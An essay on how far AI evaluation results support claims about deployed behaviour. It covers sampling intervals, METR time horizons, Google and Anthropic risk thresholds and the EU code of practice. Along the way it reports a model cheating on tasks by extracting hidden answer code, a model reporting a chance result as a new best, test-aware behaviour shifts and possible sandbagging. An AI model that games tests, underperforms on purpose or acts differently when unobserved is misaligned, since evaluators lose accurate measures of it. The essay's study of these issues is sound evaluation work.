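Suppose the shop's agent refuses the wrongful refund in 190 of 200 runs, and the shop wants to tell its insurer that the agent can be trusted with refunds. The runs support a success probability between 0.91 and 0.97 for the simulated customers in the specification. The insurer cares about real customers next month, and the shop needs four premises to draw a conclusion about them from these runs.

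| Premise | What it lets the shop infer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The runs are independent and the check is right | The success probability under this specification | One slow server or one loophole can affect many runs at once |
| The agent made a full effort, with adequate tools, instructions and budget | What the agent can do | A better set-up might have raised the rate |
| The agent behaves the same way outside tests | What it would do in use | It may recognise a test |
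| The scenarios represent real requests | How often it would succeed in use | Real customers may push harder than simulated ones |

Not every claim needs all four. The shop mostly cares what its agent will do at work. Someone worried that a model could help criminals break into networks cares more about what the model can do, because the criminals will supply the tools and effort themselves.

### Why a 95% interval doesn't make the claim 95% certain

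The interval from 0.91 to 0.97 allows for chance in the 200 runs and for nothing else. Say the shop is 95% confident in the interval, 90% confident that the agent had an adequate set-up, 90% confident that it behaves the same outside tests, and 80% confident that the simulated customers are realistic. If these judgements are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.62.

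Unlimited runs would raise the first factor to 1 but the product to only 0.65. The shop would gain far more by having real people play some of the customers.

The 62% is a rough figure, and probably too low as a confidence in the claim itself, because an agent can be trustworthy even if the argument for it is flawed. Someone could also make any claim look weak by splitting its premises into ever smaller ones and multiplying their probabilities. But the calculation shows where the doubt comes from, and here little of it comes from the number of runs.

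### Runs in which the model cheated

Even estimating a success probability from runs can fail if the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

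Suppose 100 runs contain 50 honest successes, 20 cheats and 30 honest failures. The success rate is 50% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops them. Without cheating, the model could have succeeded in anywhere from 50% to 70% of runs, since nobody knows how those 20 runs would have gone. A thousand more runs would leave this range about as wide. METR thinks the prompts in a test influence how often a model cheats, so a prompt that clearly prohibits cheating might narrow the range.

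### Presence and absence

A claim about ability covers more set-ups than any evaluator can try. Write p(s) for the success probability with set-up s, which includes the prompt, the tools, the token budget and any extra training. "The system can do this" means that p(s) reaches some useful level c in at least one set-up that a user could arrange. "The system can't do this" means that

max p(s) < c,

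where the maximum covers all of those set-ups. A test estimates p only for the set-ups that the evaluator tried. Apart from sampling error, its best result is therefore a lower bound on the maximum.

Showing that an ability is present takes less evidence than showing that it is absent. Success with one set-up is enough. Three successes in ten attempts, for example, proved that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated cyberattack. An evaluator who sees no success in 200 attempts can rule out a success probability above about 1.5%, but only for that set-up. In the coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 solved nearly twice as many tasks with one scaffold as with the other, and no number of runs with the weaker scaffold alone would have revealed the difference.

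Evaluators call the search for a good set-up *elicitation*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its process. METR first tries the model on a small development set of tasks, where it picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It runs the larger test set only after this, so that it can't tune the set-up to the test tasks. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens. This all usually takes at least one to two weeks, and a determined user may spend longer on a single task.

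A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is stronger if the evaluator tests something that the ability requires. A model that can't write a working exploit is unlikely to carry out an attack that depends on one. Google uses this reasoning for multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, which test knowledge that an attacker would need but that isn't enough to cause harm. A low score is therefore evidence that the model can't help much, but a high score proves very little. Google argues similarly that a model must be good at hiding its actions and understanding its own situation before it can seriously undermine human control. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four challenges that tested whether it could hide its actions and three of eleven that tested whether it understood its situation.

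These arguments still depend on the premise about effort, and also on the tested capability being necessary for harm. If a model could do harm without stealth, perhaps because nobody was watching, its failure on the stealth challenges would not be reassuring.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google's safety framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For cybersecurity, a model reaches the level if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm on a severe scale. No benchmark measures that directly, so Google sets an *alert threshold* on tests it can run. The threshold is meant to flag when a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment.

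The gap between the two has to be larger than the progress a model is likely to make between assessments. That progress could be large, since Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many of the hard hacking challenges as the Gemini 2.5 models.

The model's score of eleven out of twelve put it over the alert threshold. But it solved none of the 13 newer end-to-end challenges, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level. Google kept its cybersecurity safeguards in place as a precaution.

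Zero out of 13 is stronger evidence than a low average would be, because a single success in many attempts would have counted. Even so, if the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, the 95% upper limit on the share the model could solve would be 21%. They weren't a random sample, because Google developed them with an outside company to be harder and more realistic. A bigger problem is that the critical level concerns help to human attackers, but the challenges test the model working alone. A model that completes nine-tenths of an attack and then gets stuck scores zero, though a human partner might be able to finish it.

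Google's framework also has a category for uncertain results. If Google can't rule out from the evidence that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards. Bhardwaj's scheme has a similar "inconclusive" verdict, but it allows a person to release the software anyway. Google's approach gives developers who want to avoid the burden of safeguards a reason to test more thoroughly. Google placed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks until further analysis convinced it that the model was below the CCL.

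A threshold that changes between models can't show whether the models have become more dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for these risks, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did not, because Google had revised the framework in the meantime. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher on one set of biology tests and about the same on another. Google disclosed the revision and kept the safeguards. The revised framework may well be better, since it is based on expected harm in the world rather than mainly on capability in isolation.

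### Anthropic's move away from binary thresholds

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it assesses and limits the risks of its models. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under it. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that section of the model's system card, the policy now puts less emphasis on binary thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

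Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human performance on every task in the test suite for automated AI research, so the tests could no longer distinguish a model that can replace researchers from one that is only very good at such tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't yet replace its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

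Part of the evidence was a survey of 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. The evidence also included a list of the model's mistakes. In one case, it ran about 160 experiments with identical code and recorded a result roughly two standard deviations above the average as a new best, although chance alone should produce three or four results that high in 160 runs. Repeating runs this way would raise the model's score on a benchmark that takes the best result, but anyone reading the record can see that the model discovered nothing.

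The assessment still included scores on two long virology tasks, where the model got 0.81 and 0.94 against a benchmark of 0.80. Chance could easily produce the 0.01 margin on the first. Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, and added safeguards. It judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons, mainly because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones.

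METR and Epoch AI also tested the model before its release. In one test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning task. The two organizations had very little time, so the summary treats their results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The results are therefore good evidence of what the model can do but poor evidence of what it can't.

### METR's time horizons

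A threshold on a benchmark becomes useless once every new model exceeds it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced an alternative scale with no fixed top, the *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a probability of 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself works.

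METR estimates the horizon as follows:

1. Pay professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where reliable times are missing, use experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
2. Run the AI agent six times on each task.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success probability from the human time.
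4. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and do the same for 80%.

If p is the success probability on a task that takes people a time t, the curve has the form

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)ᵇ,

where h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At t = h, the odds are even. For an 80% chance of success, the odds must be 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/b).

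OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figure of 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. Together, these give a value of about 0.8 for b. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend too much on the method and on broken tasks. If even 2% of the short tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99% on them.

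The shop should therefore check which horizon a headline quotes, since half of all runs at the 50% horizon fail. That 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal ratios on this scale don't necessarily mean equal progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

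*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the harsher criticism that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. GPT-5's results show this variation. But METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, which should already account for some of this effect, so a factor of ten seems high.

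### How wide the intervals are

METR's intervals are very wide for the strongest models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower end, a difference of more than a year of progress if horizons double about every four months.

The interval extends further upwards because the model succeeded on most of the tasks. Only failures show where an agent's ability ends, and too few tasks were long enough to produce them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

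Some errors aren't reflected in the interval. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its model had lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

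The growth rate is much steadier and changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, because overestimating all horizons by the same factor doesn't change their doubling time. METR's data therefore support the claim that horizons double every few months better than the claim that a particular model has a horizon of 12 hours.

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports its main findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite contains much longer tasks, but most of their human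 completion times are estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes, even if it is about right.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. The people it timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a freelancer with no background two hours. An employee who knows the project may need much less time. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

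*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those in OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The corresponding benchmark horizons would be about nine hours and six hours.

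The size of this gap is doubtful. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index, not measured by running these models on METR's tasks. The two figures also cover different work, and employees may give a model vague requests or jobs they already expect to be difficult. The direction of the gap is easier to believe because, according to Faisal, OpenAI itself says its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original suite. The shop should therefore test its agent on real refund requests under supervision before relying on any horizon.

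### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two. More runs can't remove the resulting bias. Suppose the shop's agent refuses the refund 98% of the time when it suspects a test and 85% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of the test runs, its success probability in the test is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.967.

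After 1,000 runs, the shop might have a 95% interval from 0.954 to 0.976 for the agent's refusal rate. The interval is narrow and correct for the test, but the agent's refusal rate with real customers is only 0.85.

A model might fail a test for dangerous abilities on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR addressed this possibility for GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also completed a checklist about whether the measured capabilities could be misleading.

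An evaluator can compare runs in which the reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. For the shop's agent, this would reveal the gap between 98% and 85%, as long as the agent always writes it down when it suspects a test. Google found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning records appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output, but warns that this legibility may be fragile. An outside evaluator also needs the developer's permission to read the raw reasoning, as METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

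### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has turned several of these premises into commitments for AI companies. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act. The code is optional, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce these rules was to begin on 2 August 2026.

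The code addresses the premise about effort most directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. Companies can, for example, adjust the computing power per answer or give the model better tools or further training. A company would fall short if it tested its model with a short prompt and no tools when a criminal could easily write a better prompt and add tools.

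Independent evaluators must test the model too. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions: the company can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it can't find a qualified evaluator. The similarity judgement rests partly on benchmark scores, so the error bars on those scores matter here as well.

During development, companies may use lighter tests, such as automated ones, that needn't meet the code's detailed standards for evaluations. But they must do a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the market. This makes sense because companies can use a lighter test to decide when to look more closely, even if it can't support a claim of safety.

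The code lets each company choose its criteria for acceptable risk, but requires it to describe and justify them. A company could therefore use numerical thresholds, expert judgement or both.

### Numbers or experts

The case for numerical thresholds is mostly about incentives. A developer stands to lose a lot of money if it can't release a finished model, and the experts who assess the model often work for the developer. A threshold set beforehand is harder to adjust in the developer's favor than expert judgment. Outsiders can also calculate the threshold's error rates and check whether the developer applied it.

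Expert judgement is often difficult to check even when the experts are independent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which is better than saying nothing about them. But readers still have to trust METR, which says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

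The argument for relying on expert judgement is that test scores measure the wrong thing, or soon will. Claude Mythos Preview beat people on every research task in Anthropic's suite and still made mistakes that a good researcher wouldn't. Anyone applying a rule based on those scores would have concluded that the model could replace researchers. Experts can also notice when a model took a shortcut, ran out of tokens or was given a broken task, which the score doesn't show.

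Gemini 3 Pro's hacking results can be used to argue for or against relying on expert judgement. The model solved eleven of twelve challenges, which crossed Google's threshold, but it failed a harder test. A defender of judgement would say that Google's experts reached a more accurate conclusion by checking the harder challenges. A sceptic would object that Google turned to them after the model had crossed the threshold. The sceptic is partly wrong, because Google meant the threshold as an alarm and never as the danger level. But the suspicion would carry less weight if companies always announced in advance how many of the new challenges a model must solve to change their decision.

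Safeguards should apply automatically when a test result crosses a numerical threshold, and experts who want to lift them should have to publish their reasons. Experts should also be free to add safeguards before a threshold is crossed, because tests miss some dangers, and a needless precaution usually does less harm than a missed danger. Google's practice is close to this, although its experts make the final decision.

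Experts can also let others check their judgement by stating probabilities before the results come in. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of no more than about 40 hours. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about a working week, near the top of her range. A few dozen such forecasts could show whether an expert is well calibrated, but one is not enough.
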